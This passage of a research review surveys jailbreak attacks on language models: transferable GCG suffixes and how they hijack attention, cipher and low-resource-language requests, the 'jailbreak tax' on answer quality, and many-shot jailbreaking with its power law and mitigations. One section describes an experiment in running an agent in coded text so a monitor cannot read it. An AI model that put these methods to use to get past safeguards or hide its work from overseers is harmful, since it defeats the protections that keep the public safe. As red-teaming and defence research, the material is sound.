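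On three of the four models, the best predictor of whether a suffix would work on a new request was how far it pushed the model's activity away from refusal. On Vicuna, how strongly the request triggered refusal without the suffix mattered more. Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests had little influence. These are mostly correlations. Altering the search to favour a stronger push raised the average success rate on Llama 3.2 only from 1.4% to 2.1% at best, so other factors evidently matter too.

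In Ball and colleagues' one comparison between models, suffixes built on Llama-3.2-1B worked much better on Qwen2.5-3B than Qwen suffixes worked on Llama. Similarity between the models can't alone explain this, because it is the same in both directions. They point out that Llama was better defended. It seems that a suffix strong enough to break a resistant model will often break a weaker one, but a suffix only just strong enough for the weaker model won't break the resistant one.

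### Did Vicuna transfer because it had learned from ChatGPT?

Zou and colleagues suggested a special case of the similarity argument. A model trained on another's answers may pick up some of its weaknesses, so a suffix that works on Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers, would be more likely to work on GPT-3.5. The evidence for this is mixed.

The best support comes from a controlled experiment by Angell and colleagues. They took three open models as students and trained each one only on a teacher model's answers to harmless questions. Each teacher came from a different model family than its student. In all three pairs, the two models became more similar, and jailbreaks that were strong on the student became more likely to work on the teacher. The same was true of suffixes built with GCG. So a model can inherit another model's weaknesses by imitating its ordinary answers, or at least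 become more useful for finding them.

Zou and colleagues had partly tested this explanation themselves in 2023. Suffixes built on models that had learned from Claude's answers transferred better than suffixes from the other models they tried. But they reported an average over a group of commercial models, so the result doesn't show whether transfer to Claude improved, as the explanation predicts.

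Their main results also support the explanation less than they first appear to. If Vicuna were a good stand-in for GPT-3.5 in particular, suffixes built only on Vicuna should have worked best on GPT-3.5. They worked on 34.3% of requests to GPT-3.5, 34.5% to GPT-4 and 31.7% to PaLM-2, a Google model whose answers Vicuna had not learned from. The comparison is uneven, because PaLM-2 gave eight replies per prompt and GPT-4 answered more of the requests without any suffix. Still, the suffixes worked clearly better on GPT-3.5 only when the team also built them on Guanaco or used several together.

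The clearest evidence against the explanation comes from a Llama 2 student model that Meade and colleagues trained. The student learned refusal directly from Llama-2-7B-chat and started from the same base model, so suffixes built on it should have had about as good a chance as any of working on Llama-2-7B-chat. The team built suffixes on 21 models and combinations of models, including this student, and almost none of the suffixes worked on Llama-2-7B-chat.

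Suffixes seem to transfer better when the small model has learned from the target's answers, but that isn't enough when the target is well defended. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was not well defended, since the role-play prompts that people shared online usually worked on it too. The suffixes' success in 2023 probably depended on both Vicuna's resemblance to the commercial models and those models' weak defences, and the published tests don't separate the two.

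Angell and colleagues argue more broadly that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, not merely gaps in safety training of the kind Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalization. Angell and colleagues' training experiment shows that more similar models share more weaknesses. But two models with similar representations could also have similar gaps in safety training, so the result doesn't rule out the older explanation.

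### Images that work on one model only

Many newer models accept pictures as well as text, and attackers can search for a picture much as they search for a suffix. The search is easier in one respect, because a pixel's brightness can change by tiny amounts, while a suffix can only change by whole tokens. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested this on more than 40 open models. The pictures reliably jailbroke the models they were made for, even when one picture was made for eight models at once, but they had little or no effect on any other model.

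Sharing a language model or an image-processing component made no clear difference to transfer between the two models. Partial transfer appeared only between near-copies, such as models that started out identical and were then trained on slightly different data, or two stages of one model's training. Transfer improved when the team built a picture using a larger group of models that closely resembled the target.

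This fits the idea that transfer depends on similarity, but for images to transfer, the models had to be far more alike than Vicuna and GPT-4 are. This may be because a picture has so many adjustable values that a search can fit it to the peculiarities of a single model. Text suffixes have a milder form of the same problem. In the 2023 experiments, transfer to commercial models improved during the first half of the search and then began to decline, even though the suffix's fit to its source models kept improving slightly.

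### What lasted

Of the 2023 results, transfer to leading commercial models has held up worst. The search still works on many models when the attacker has their parameters, as results on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 show, but less uniformly than it did on Vicuna. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) built each suffix for a single request and tried it on hundreds of others. On average, a suffix worked on 35% of the requests to Qwen2.5-1.5B, 11% to Gemma2-2B and 2% to Llama-3.1-8B.

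Even the gradient, which gave the method its name, may matter less than it seemed. When Hofer and colleagues replaced it with random proposals in part of their agent test on Qwen3-4B, the success rate was about 33%, compared with about 25% for the standard version. The attack still needed the model's next-word probabilities, which a model's owner can always see but a chat service usually doesn't show.

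The more lasting contribution may be what researchers have learned from suffixes about how refusal works. To find out how a suffix affects the reply, Ben-Tov and colleagues built 1,200 suffixes on Gemma2-2B and combined them with 741 harmful requests, producing nearly 900,000 prompts.

In a chat model, a few fixed tokens between the user's message and the answer mark the change of speaker. As the model processes these tokens, a mechanism called attention brings in information from everything before them, and this information strongly influences whether the model begins to refuse. When the team kept the suffix's information from reaching these tokens in 1,000 successful jailbreaks, nearly all of them failed. Copying the attention results at these tokens from successful jailbreaks into failed ones made most of the failed ones succeed.

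A successful suffix seems to work by displacing information about the request. In Gemma's later layers, the suffix supplied almost all of the information that reached the last token before the answer, while the harmful request contributed very little. Ordinary instructions, random text and even a hand-written jailbreak dominated this information less. Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to dominate more, with a correlation of 0.55. This fits well with the finding by Ball and colleagues, because the model's activity where the answer begins should move away from refusal if little information about the harmful request reaches that point.

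The suffix evidently does more than get the model to start its reply with a word like "Sure". GCG's original objective was based on the idea that a model that starts this way will carry on by itself. But when Ben-Tov and colleagues started the reply with an agreeing phrase themselves and then blocked the same flow of information, most of the jailbreaks they tested still failed.

The team used the discovery to build a simple defence that reduces the strongest 1% of the attention signals running from the user's message to those last few tokens. On a set of prompts that had succeeded about 60% of the time, the success rate fell to 9% on Gemma2-2B, 16% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24% on Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on two tests of general usefulness dropped by at most about two percentage points. Filters that detect nonsensical text can also stop these suffixes, but this defence acts on the mechanism that makes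 them work.

The same intervention worked on models from three companies, which is some evidence that the mechanism is not specific to Gemma. However, the models are all small, and the team did not try to show that a suffix that dominates in one model will also dominate in another. Testing the mechanism on a closed frontier model would require access to its internals, so for now only its developer can arrange such a test.

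## Coded text and less common languages: attacks that need a capable model

Tests on Vicuna made nonsense suffixes look more dangerous than they proved to be for later frontier models. Tests of coded text on small models instead understate the danger, because the attack fails when a model can't read the code, which makes the model look safe.

The attack succeeds only if the model can interpret the request, answers instead of refusing, and gives an answer that is correct and detailed enough to help. GPT-3.5 mostly failed at the first step when Wei and colleagues sent it requests in Base64, which GPT-4 could read.

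### Codes that GPT-4 could read

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, compared the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several well-known codes. They used 199 requests from each of 11 areas, such as crime, insults and privacy, and had the models reply in code too. For each code, people read 50 replies to crime-related requests and checked whether they were natural and relevant. GPT-4 then judged which replies were unsafe. These are the results for crime-related requests in English:

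| Code | GPT-3.5, valid replies | GPT-4, valid replies | GPT-3.5, unsafe replies | GPT-4, unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ASCII (letters as numbers) | 48% | 100% | 37.2% | 68.3% |
| Caesar (shifted alphabet) | 0% | 94% | – | 73.4% |
| Morse | 0% | 86% | – | 55.3% |
| Atbash (reversed alphabet) | 0% | 24% | – | – |

The dashes mark codes in which a model gave too few valid replies for the team to report a rate. A researcher who tested the Caesar cipher only on GPT-3.5 would have concluded that the attack didn't work, but it succeeded on almost three-quarters of the requests to GPT-4. Across all 11 areas, ASCII averaged 23.7% on GPT-3.5 and 72.1% on GPT-4.

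The open-weight models of the time would have been even less informative. Yuan and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 2, and none could reply in the Caesar cipher. In ASCII, the 7-billion-parameter version gave valid replies 6% of the time and unsafe ones 2%, and the two larger versions gave no valid replies. Falcon-180B couldn't use either code, so size alone was not enough to make a model capable of this.

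Claude 2 gave valid replies in ASCII 96% of the time, and none of them was unsafe. Falcon also had an unsafe rate of zero, but Claude 2, unlike Falcon, could read the requests. The ability to decode therefore doesn't by itself make a model vulnerable.

The prompts also included a few examples of harmful answers. When the team replaced these with harmless ones, GPT-4's rate fell from 73.4% to 25.6% for the Caesar cipher and from 68.3% to 2.0% for ASCII. A version with no real code scored 70.9%. The unusual setting and the examples seem to account for much of the attack's success, at least for ASCII. This weakens the paper as evidence that safety training simply fails to reach coded text, but not as evidence that a code only works against a model that can read it.

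Two papers from 2024 support that last point. *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (2024) found that larger models could decode more complicated ciphers, and argued that this made them more vulnerable. Smaller models sometimes decoded just enough of a message for the jailbreak to work. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) found that asking for an answer in the Caesar cipher almost doubled the success rate among attempts where the model had understood the question. Among all attempts it made no notable difference, because the models so often failed to follow the request. An average over all attempts can therefore hide a weakness that will matter more as models improve.

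### Languages with little training data

Translation can disguise a request in much the same way. A low-resource language is one with little text available for training models, though it may have millions of speakers. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests into 12 languages, sent them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and translated the replies back. Human readers labelled each reply as on-topic engagement with the request, a refusal, or unclear.

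| Language | Engaged | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Italian | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |

The paper's main figure, 79%, is the share of requests for which the attack worked in at least one of the four low-resource languages (the last four in the table). The same calculation gives 22% for four languages with a moderate amount of data and 11% for four with a lot.

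GPT-4 refused nearly everything in Italian, so its safety training carried over to other languages it knew well. In Hmong, it refused fewer than 5% of the requests, but two-thirds of its replies were unclear, and in the low-resource languages it often only named the language or translated the request. The attack's success rate in Hmong was low because GPT-4 was bad at Hmong. A later model that knew the language better, with no additional safety training in it, would probably have answered more of the requests.

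Yong and colleagues also retried Base64, and GPT-4 refused 99.6% of the requests. Wei and colleagues had used different requests, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but the drop in the attack's success rate from 34% to 0.2% within months suggests that OpenAI had patched the Base64 attack specifically, as Yong and colleagues suspected. The ASCII and Caesar attacks still worked on the same June 2023 version of GPT-4.

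### How useful the answers were

A reply can be on topic and still be useless. Yong and colleagues published, as a successful attack, an example in which GPT-4 appeared to start explaining in Scots Gaelic how to build an explosive. The published reply was cut off after the first step. Souly and colleagues sent the same request to the same version of GPT-4 three times and read the complete replies. All three opened much like the published one, then gave general advice that would fit almost any project, such as gathering materials, assembling the parts and testing the result. None contained usable information about explosives.

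This one request out of 520 shows that "engaged" was too generous a standard, though not that the other successes were empty too. Yong and colleagues had already noticed that GPT-4's translated answers were less detailed than its answers to the role-play prompt AIM.

Souly and colleagues' scores suggest that a large share of apparent successes were useless, though they don't give a single figure. They rated each reply from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing it was, with 0 for any refusal. Of the 37 jailbreaks they tried on GPT-4o, only two averaged more than 0.5. A persistent attacker would do much better than these averages suggest, though, since picking the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request gave an average of 0.95.

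Souly and colleagues suspected that so many replies were poor because the jailbreaks themselves made models less capable. This is hard to test with harmful requests, because a low score may just reflect reluctance. So the team applied jailbreaks to harmless questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing would score about 25%. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4 got 78% right when asked normally. Its score fell below 50% when the questions were in Zulu or Hmong, and to 35% when they were in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution code.

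They also tried the jailbreaks on Dolphin, an open-weight model that its developers had trained to answer harmful requests. Dolphin needs no jailbreak, so adding one could only change the quality of its answers. With Base64, ROT13 or Zulu, its score dropped to nearly zero because it couldn't understand the text. Low scores on a jailbreak test are usually read as a sign of safety, so Dolphin would have looked almost perfectly safe against coded requests despite having no safeguards.

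A weak model may also fail in a way that is harder to notice than gibberish. In Failure First's pilot, small models invented a harmless meaning for text they couldn't decode.

### The jailbreak tax

Souly and colleagues' finding was reassuring in one respect, because an attacker who got past a model's refusals might still get bad advice. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this loss of quality more exactly. The quality of weapon instructions is hard to judge, and researchers rarely have a version of the same model without safety training for comparison. The team avoided both problems by making models refuse questions with known answers.

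They did this in three ways. They gave some models standing instructions to refuse questions on biology or mathematics, and trained others to refuse them. They could not retrain Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they rewrote school maths problems to be about things like bombs or drug trafficking, which triggered the model's existing refusals. To check that strange wording alone wasn't causing mistakes, they also made a version about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems the model could solve in that form.

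The team then applied eight jailbreaks and marked the answers. If B is the model's normal accuracy and J is its accuracy on the questions it answers when jailbroken, the jailbreak tax is

(B − J) / B.

A tax of zero means the jailbroken model does as well as usual, and a tax of 100% means it gets nothing right. Because J leaves out refusals, the tax measures answer quality separately from how often the jailbreak works.

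The largest tax, up to 92%, came from PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt until the target answers. Llama-3.1-70B normally solved 94% of the school maths problems, so a loss of that size would leave it solving fewer than one in ten. On the hardest competition problems, translating the question could reduce the model's accuracy by more than 40% of its normal level. But accuracy fell little when the jailbreak filled the prompt with examples or just countered the instruction to refuse. The size of the loss therefore depended on the attack, and getting past a refusal did not always cause a large one. A high success rate also did not predict a low tax. PAIR and a related method got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, while the tax on that model reached 26%.

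Nikolić and colleagues also repeated the test on Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. They found a similar tax on all three and concluded that greater capability did not reduce it.

This may have little to do with the target model. PAIR rewrites the prompt, and if it distorts the question, even a very good model will answer the wrong one. The team worried about this and tested a version that told the rewriting model to leave the question unchanged. None of the eight jailbreaks used coded text, where a more capable model would have the clearest advantage.

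### The tax on stronger models

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, by Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, reached the opposite conclusion in May 2026. The team tested five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and ran Opus 4.6 a second time with maximum thinking. They used 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which involved codes. Most came from experienced testers attacking Anthropic's real safeguards rather than from academic papers.

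Each jailbreak placed the question in a fixed template, so no second model could garble it. The questions came from five harmless multiple-choice tests, mostly on biology topics such as laboratory protocols, virology and DNA cloning. For every combination of model, test and jailbreak, the team tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. They did the same without a jailbreak.

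Their main measure, relative loss, is calculated like the jailbreak tax, except that it also counts questions the model didn't answer. It differs from absolute loss, which is the drop in accuracy in percentage points. On the DNA cloning test, Haiku 4.5 scored 57.6% normally and an average of 39.7% when jailbroken. Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking scored 97.0% and 73.2%.

- Haiku 4.5 lost 57.6 − 39.7 = 17.9 points, and 17.9 / 57.6 = 31% of its normal accuracy.
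- Opus 4.6 lost 97.0 − 73.2 = 23.8 points, and 23.8 / 97.0 = 25% of its normal accuracy.

Opus lost more accuracy than Haiku in absolute terms but less in relative terms. The remaining accuracy matters most to an attacker, however, and the jailbroken Opus was still far more accurate than Haiku with no jailbreak.

The table gives accuracy on that test and on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. The last column is the average relative loss on all five tests, calculated from the published accuracies.

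| Model | GPQA, normal | GPQA, jailbroken | Cloning, normal | Cloning, jailbroken | Average relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 57.6% | 39.7% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 63.6% | 44.7% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 66.7% | 48.4% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 75.8% | 62.7% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 75.8% | 62.7% | 11.4% |
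| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% | 87.3% | 97.0% | 73.2% | 7.7% |

Most of the last figure, 7.7%, comes from the cloning test. On the other four, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost an average of about 3.5%. If anything, the figures understate the difference between weak and strong models, because a model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. GPQA has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. With that 25% subtracted from the scores, Haiku's loss on GPQA is about 64% and Opus's is about 8%.

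Better decoding seems to explain much of the improvement. In GPQA transcripts from three of the models, Zhu and colleagues found that decoding success correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.793). Opus 4.5 could read four codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. For jailbreaks without codes, most of the improvement came between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, and accuracy losses then stayed below 10%. Jailbreaks that added more text to the prompt tended to reduce accuracy more, with or without a code.

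Some of the accuracy loss remains even when a model can read the message. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each test needed by comparing a model's normal score when it answered immediately with its best score when it could reason first. Reasoning added about 25 points on GPQA but only 1 point on a mainly factual biology test. On average across the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% of its normal level on GPQA and 12.0% on the biology test. The team tentatively suggests that decoding uses some of the capacity a model needs for reasoning, and that small mistakes then build up. They call the pattern suggestive because there were only five tests, which also differed in other ways.

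A preliminary test with an AI agent found a much larger loss. The agent had to complete open-ended biology tasks by searching the web and delegating parts of the work to other agents. It ran on a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals and scored 58.6% with no jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks reduced this score by 40% on average, with losses ranging from 2% to 76%. Zhu and colleagues tried to make the agent work in coded text throughout so that a monitor couldn't read what it was doing, but it kept slipping back into ordinary English. The 40% figure therefore doesn't measure the loss from an attack that would stay hidden, and a skilled attacker could do better. The result does suggest that long tasks are still harder to do in coded text than single questions.

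All five models come from one company, so the trend needs checking elsewhere. The difference from the Llama results could be due as much to the choice of jailbreaks as to the strength of the models. But within the Claude family, the reassuring result from weaker models clearly did not hold for stronger ones. Under the same set of jailbreaks, Haiku 4.5 lost a third of its accuracy, while the best configuration of Opus 4.6 lost less than a twelfth. A developer who measured the jailbreak tax on Haiku and assumed it also protected the public from misuse of Opus would have been badly wrong. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not count on the tax when they argue that a frontier model is safe to release.

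### Whether newer models agree to answer

Zhu and colleagues used harmless questions in their main tests, so the results show how good a jailbroken model's answers would be, but not how often it would answer harmful questions. They also report that most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current filters. To find out whether newer models answer harmful coded requests, researchers have to test them with such requests.

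The best recent evidence comes from codes invented for the test. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues tried a random letter substitution on GPT-4, and it failed even with more than ten examples. They concluded that letter codes absent from a model's training data "cannot work". *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) reported much the same about the models of its time, which could decode only schemes that appeared in their training data, and often only partly.

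That limit no longer applies to some models. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested harmful requests in invented codes on models from three companies, with reasoning switched off. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 didn't refuse, but their replies were vague or gibberish. Claude Sonnet 4 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash gave harmful answers in all five attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five, though its answers had little detail and were often unfinished.

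GPT-5.5 could also use the code, but it gave a harmful answer in only one of five attempts. It generally refused in code, sometimes offering historical background instead. When Rivasseau combined the code with another known jailbreak, all five attempts succeeded. Five attempts are too few for precise rates, since one success in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. The pattern still resembles the one from 2023, with some models unable to use the code, some using it and complying, and one using it and usually refusing.

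Reasoning may help developers defend against coded requests. According to Rivasseau, a model that reasons first tends to write out the decoded request in plain English, and its ordinary safety training can then take effect. If so, greater ability would make a model more vulnerable to coded requests but also better at recognising what they say. But reasoning has not always been enough. *Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) reports that 1,287 of 1,583 harmful requests (81.3%) succeeded with at least one of several ciphers in tests on reasoning models that included OpenAI's o4-mini.

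Rivasseau expects the Claude 5 models to resist the invented codes, because Claude Fable 5 does not let users turn reasoning off, but did not test this. The paper also did not test Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The large red-team study of Claude Fable 5 doesn't give a separate success rate for coded text. A low success rate on any of these models could mean that the model refused, that it misread the code or that a filter stopped the request. Only misreading is likely to disappear as models become more capable.

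## Long prompts filled with examples

Many-shot jailbreaking works only on models that can read a very long prompt. The attacker writes an invented conversation in which an AI assistant answers one harmful question after another, and puts the real request at the end. With enough of these examples, the model may continue the pattern and answer the real request too.

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. In early 2023 a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, and within about a year the largest held 10 million. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), a study from Anthropic, tested jailbreaks that this growth had made possible. On Claude 2.0, five examples in the prompt had no effect, but 256 worked consistently. For requests about subjects such as weapons and disinformation, the share of harmful answers was still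 rising at nearly 70,000 tokens, the longest prompts tested.

Researchers had already found a short version of the attack on early models. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) cites a study in which ten examples raised the success rate on Vicuna from 1% to 87%. Claude 2.0 refused when given only a handful of examples, and the attack worked on it only with a much longer prompt, which would not have fit in Vicuna's context window. Someone who tried only short prompts on Claude 2.0 might have concluded that better safety training had solved the problem.

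### The power law

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. A model that reads several English words, each followed by its French translation, will usually translate the next word too. Anil and colleagues think many-shot jailbreaking relies on the same ability. They found that a simple formula, a power law, links the number of examples to the likelihood of a harmful answer:

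−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C n^(−α) + K

- n is the number of examples in the prompt.
- P is the probability that the model then gives a particular harmful answer, and E means the average over many requests. Because of the minus sign, a lower value means a more likely answer.
- C sets how high the curve starts, when there are few examples.
- α sets how fast the curve falls as the attacker adds more.
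- K is a floor that the curve approaches but never passes.

If K is zero, the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. C then sets the line's starting point, and α sets its slope.

If the harmful answer is a single word, P is how often the model gives it. The table uses invented values, with K = 0 and natural logarithms. With C = 10, α = 0.5 and 16 examples, the right-hand side is 10 / √16 = 2.5, so P is e^(−2.5), or about 8%.

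| Examples | C = 10, α = 0.5 | Higher start: C = 20, α = 0.5 | Steeper slope: C = 10, α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | almost 0% | 0.005% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 0.005% | 3% |
| 16 | 8% | 0.7% | 29% |
| 64 | 29% | 8% | 64% |
| 256 | 54% | 29% | 86% |

Doubling C makes the model look much safer at any given length, but the attacker can undo this by using four times as many examples. Reducing α to zero would fix the problem, because the probability would stay at 0.005% however long the prompt became.

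For longer answers, P is the probability of one exact wording, so it is not an attack success rate. But it shows the attack getting stronger even while success is too rare to observe.

Anil and colleagues found similar power laws on harmless tasks such as trivia and logic questions. This supports the idea that the attack uses ordinary in-context learning, though different processes can follow the same kind of curve. If the attack does use in-context learning, training a model to resist it may also damage the model's ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which users want.

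The team also compared models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family. The larger ones tended to learn faster from the examples (last column of the table) and so needed fewer. A test on the smallest model would therefore have understated the largest model's vulnerability. But small models were vulnerable too. About 128 examples were enough to make Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 give the undesirable answers to yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy.

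### Whether training can flatten the curve

Anil and colleagues measured the curve at several points during ordinary safety training, which raised the starting point but did not reduce the slope. They then trained models specifically to give harmless replies to many-shot prompts with up to ten examples, and tested them with up to 30. Again, only the starting point changed. They concluded that more of the same training would increase the number of examples the attack needs but would not prevent it. They also found that combining the attack with another jailbreak could reduce that number, which would offset some of the increase.

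In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a more hopeful result on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. (Nina Panickssery also co-wrote the original study.) They found the same power law in the unmodified model, then trained it on about 4,000 conversations, some ordinary chats and some many-shot attacks that ended in a proper reply. This made the slope much flatter and in some cases removed it. On one set of harmful questions, with 48 examples in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 44% of the original model's replies inappropriate and 2% of the retrained model's. On a test of attacks meant to make the model insult its user, the figure fell from 96% to zero.

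Ackerman and Panickssery credit the variety of their training data. In half of the attacks, they replaced the markers that normally show who is speaking with made-up ones, and they report that the training did not generalize without the made-up markers. Length may matter as much, because they trained on attacks about as long as the longest they tested, while the earlier team tested prompts three times as long as any in its training data.

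Their result may also not extend to the model's full context window. On one of the four test sets, the curve still sloped slightly after training, and they projected that jailbreaks would return at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They considered this out of reach because they took the model's window to be 8,192 tokens. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025), in *PANDAS*, give it as 128,000. If the larger figure is right, the projected failure is well within the window.

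Another of their results may depend on the model being weak. A company that hosts a model can strip the speaker markers from a user's message, which forces the attacker to invent substitutes. On Llama-3.1-8B, this almost eliminated the jailbreaks on all three sets of harmful questions, even without retraining. But Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that this was partly because the model failed to understand the substitutes. As with coded text, a small model's confusion can make a defence look better than it is. On Claude 2.0, using different markers did not change the slope and, if anything, seemed to make the attack more effective.

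Adding text to the prompt can also make these attacks less successful, but its position matters. When Anil and colleagues put examples of refusals before a 205-example attack on Claude 2.0, the success rate on requests involving deception fell only from 61% to 54%. Warnings placed both before and after the attack reduced it to 2%. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that one example of a refusal lowered the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 63.5% to 58.0% when placed at the start of the prompt and to 4.2% when placed at the end.

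### More examples do not always help on 8B models

Ma and colleagues tested the attack on open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all released in 2024. They used AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. They tried each request three times, and Llama Guard judged the replies. The table shows the success rate of the ordinary many-shot attack by number of examples.

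| Model | 0 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.6% | 3.1% | 16.2% | 31.9% | 45.0% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 7.1% | 8.9% | 10.6% | 11.0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 1.4% | 34.2% | 34.0% | 32.1% | 36.2% | 32.9% |
| OpenChat-3.6-8B | 25.2% | 43.7% | 45.4% | 48.1% | 50.8% | – |

The attack clearly works on small models, but the steady rise in success with more examples seen on Claude 2.0 mostly doesn't appear. GLM-4 was about as vulnerable after eight examples as after 128. Llama 3.1 became more vulnerable up to 64 examples and then slightly less so. That drop is small enough to be chance, but Ma and colleagues' stronger version of the attack also peaked at 64 examples, after which its success rate fell from 74.2% to 57.7%.

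Ma and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The first is that models of this size can accept a long prompt but may not use all of it well. The second is that developers had read about the attack by then, and Meta had trained Llama 3.1 against long-context attacks. If that training used prompts of a particular length, resistance could be strongest around that length. The first reason would make small models poor stand-ins for large ones, while the second would apply to any model released after the original paper.

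These results conflict less with the power law than they seem to. Ackerman and Panickssery found the law on the same Llama model, but they stopped at 48 examples, before the peak. They also measured the probability of a fixed harmful answer, while Ma and colleagues counted harmful replies. These two measures can move in opposite directions. *Compromesso! Italian Many-Shot Jailbreaks Undermine the Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, on every model tested, unsafe answers became more probable as examples were added, with diminishing returns. Yet the share of Gemma 2B's actual replies that were unsafe fell at 32 examples.

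*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) raised a more basic challenge. It tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on 50 clearly harmful requests, using prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. The attacks' success rate often peaked early, fell as the prompt grew, and rose again near the maximum length. Prompt length mattered more than the number of examples. On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones, and even meaningless filler text could work. These results suggest that the attacks worked because the models' safety training was less reliable in long prompts, not because the models learned to be harmful from the examples.

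The design of the experiment weakens this conclusion. Most of the prompts opened with a malicious instruction, which is itself a jailbreak. When the opening instruction was harmless, the models mostly resisted until the prompt was close to its maximum length. Much of the study may therefore measure how well a separate jailbreak works in a long prompt, rather than how much a model learns from examples.

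Kim and colleagues also tested the version of Llama-3.1-8B from before Meta trained it to follow instructions. In line with the original study, harmful examples made this version more vulnerable and harmless ones did not. The finished model resisted harmful examples better than the earlier version, but harmless ones worse. This suggests that the content of the examples mattered before the training, and that the training taught the model to resist the best-known form of the attack.

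The studies also disagree about whether varied examples work better. On Claude 2.0, examples from a single unrelated topic failed where a mixture of topics succeeded. Ma and colleagues also found a mixture useful, but Kim and colleagues saw no consistent advantage. They took their examples from public datasets, while the original team generated new ones, and they suggest that unfamiliar examples may be more effective.

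Chen and colleagues looked for the cause in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. As they increased the number of harmful examples from one to 16, the models' activity on the same request moved gradually from the region typical of harmful requests to the region typical of harmless ones. This resembles the shift away from refusal that Ball and colleagues found with suffixes. Chen and colleagues argue mathematically that the examples act like a temporary round of harmful training, but their derivation relies on approximations, so the account is plausible rather than proven. The shift can't be the whole explanation, since Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to only about one in six of Ma and colleagues' requests at 16 examples.

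### Frontier models since the original paper

There is little public evidence on recent frontier models, and most of it comes from studies of other attacks that included many-shot jailbreaking for comparison. *Safety Paradox* (Hoang, Le and colleagues, 2026) made the widest comparison, testing seven models on the 520 AdvBench requests. Its many-shot prompts averaged about 75,000 tokens, slightly more than the longest prompts Anil and colleagues used for harmful requests to Claude 2.0.

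| Target model | Many-shot success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.4% |

The commercial models resisted almost completely, but Qwen3-235B did not. It is far larger and newer than the models in the 8B studies, so neither size nor a recent release date guarantees protection.

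Chen and colleagues report higher rates, about 10% on both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 256 examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 10.7% and DeepSeek-V3 reached 12.1%, and both became more vulnerable as the prompts grew. The prompt lengths for some of these figures are uncertain because the paper reports 63.5% for Llama-3.1-8B at both 32 and 64 examples.

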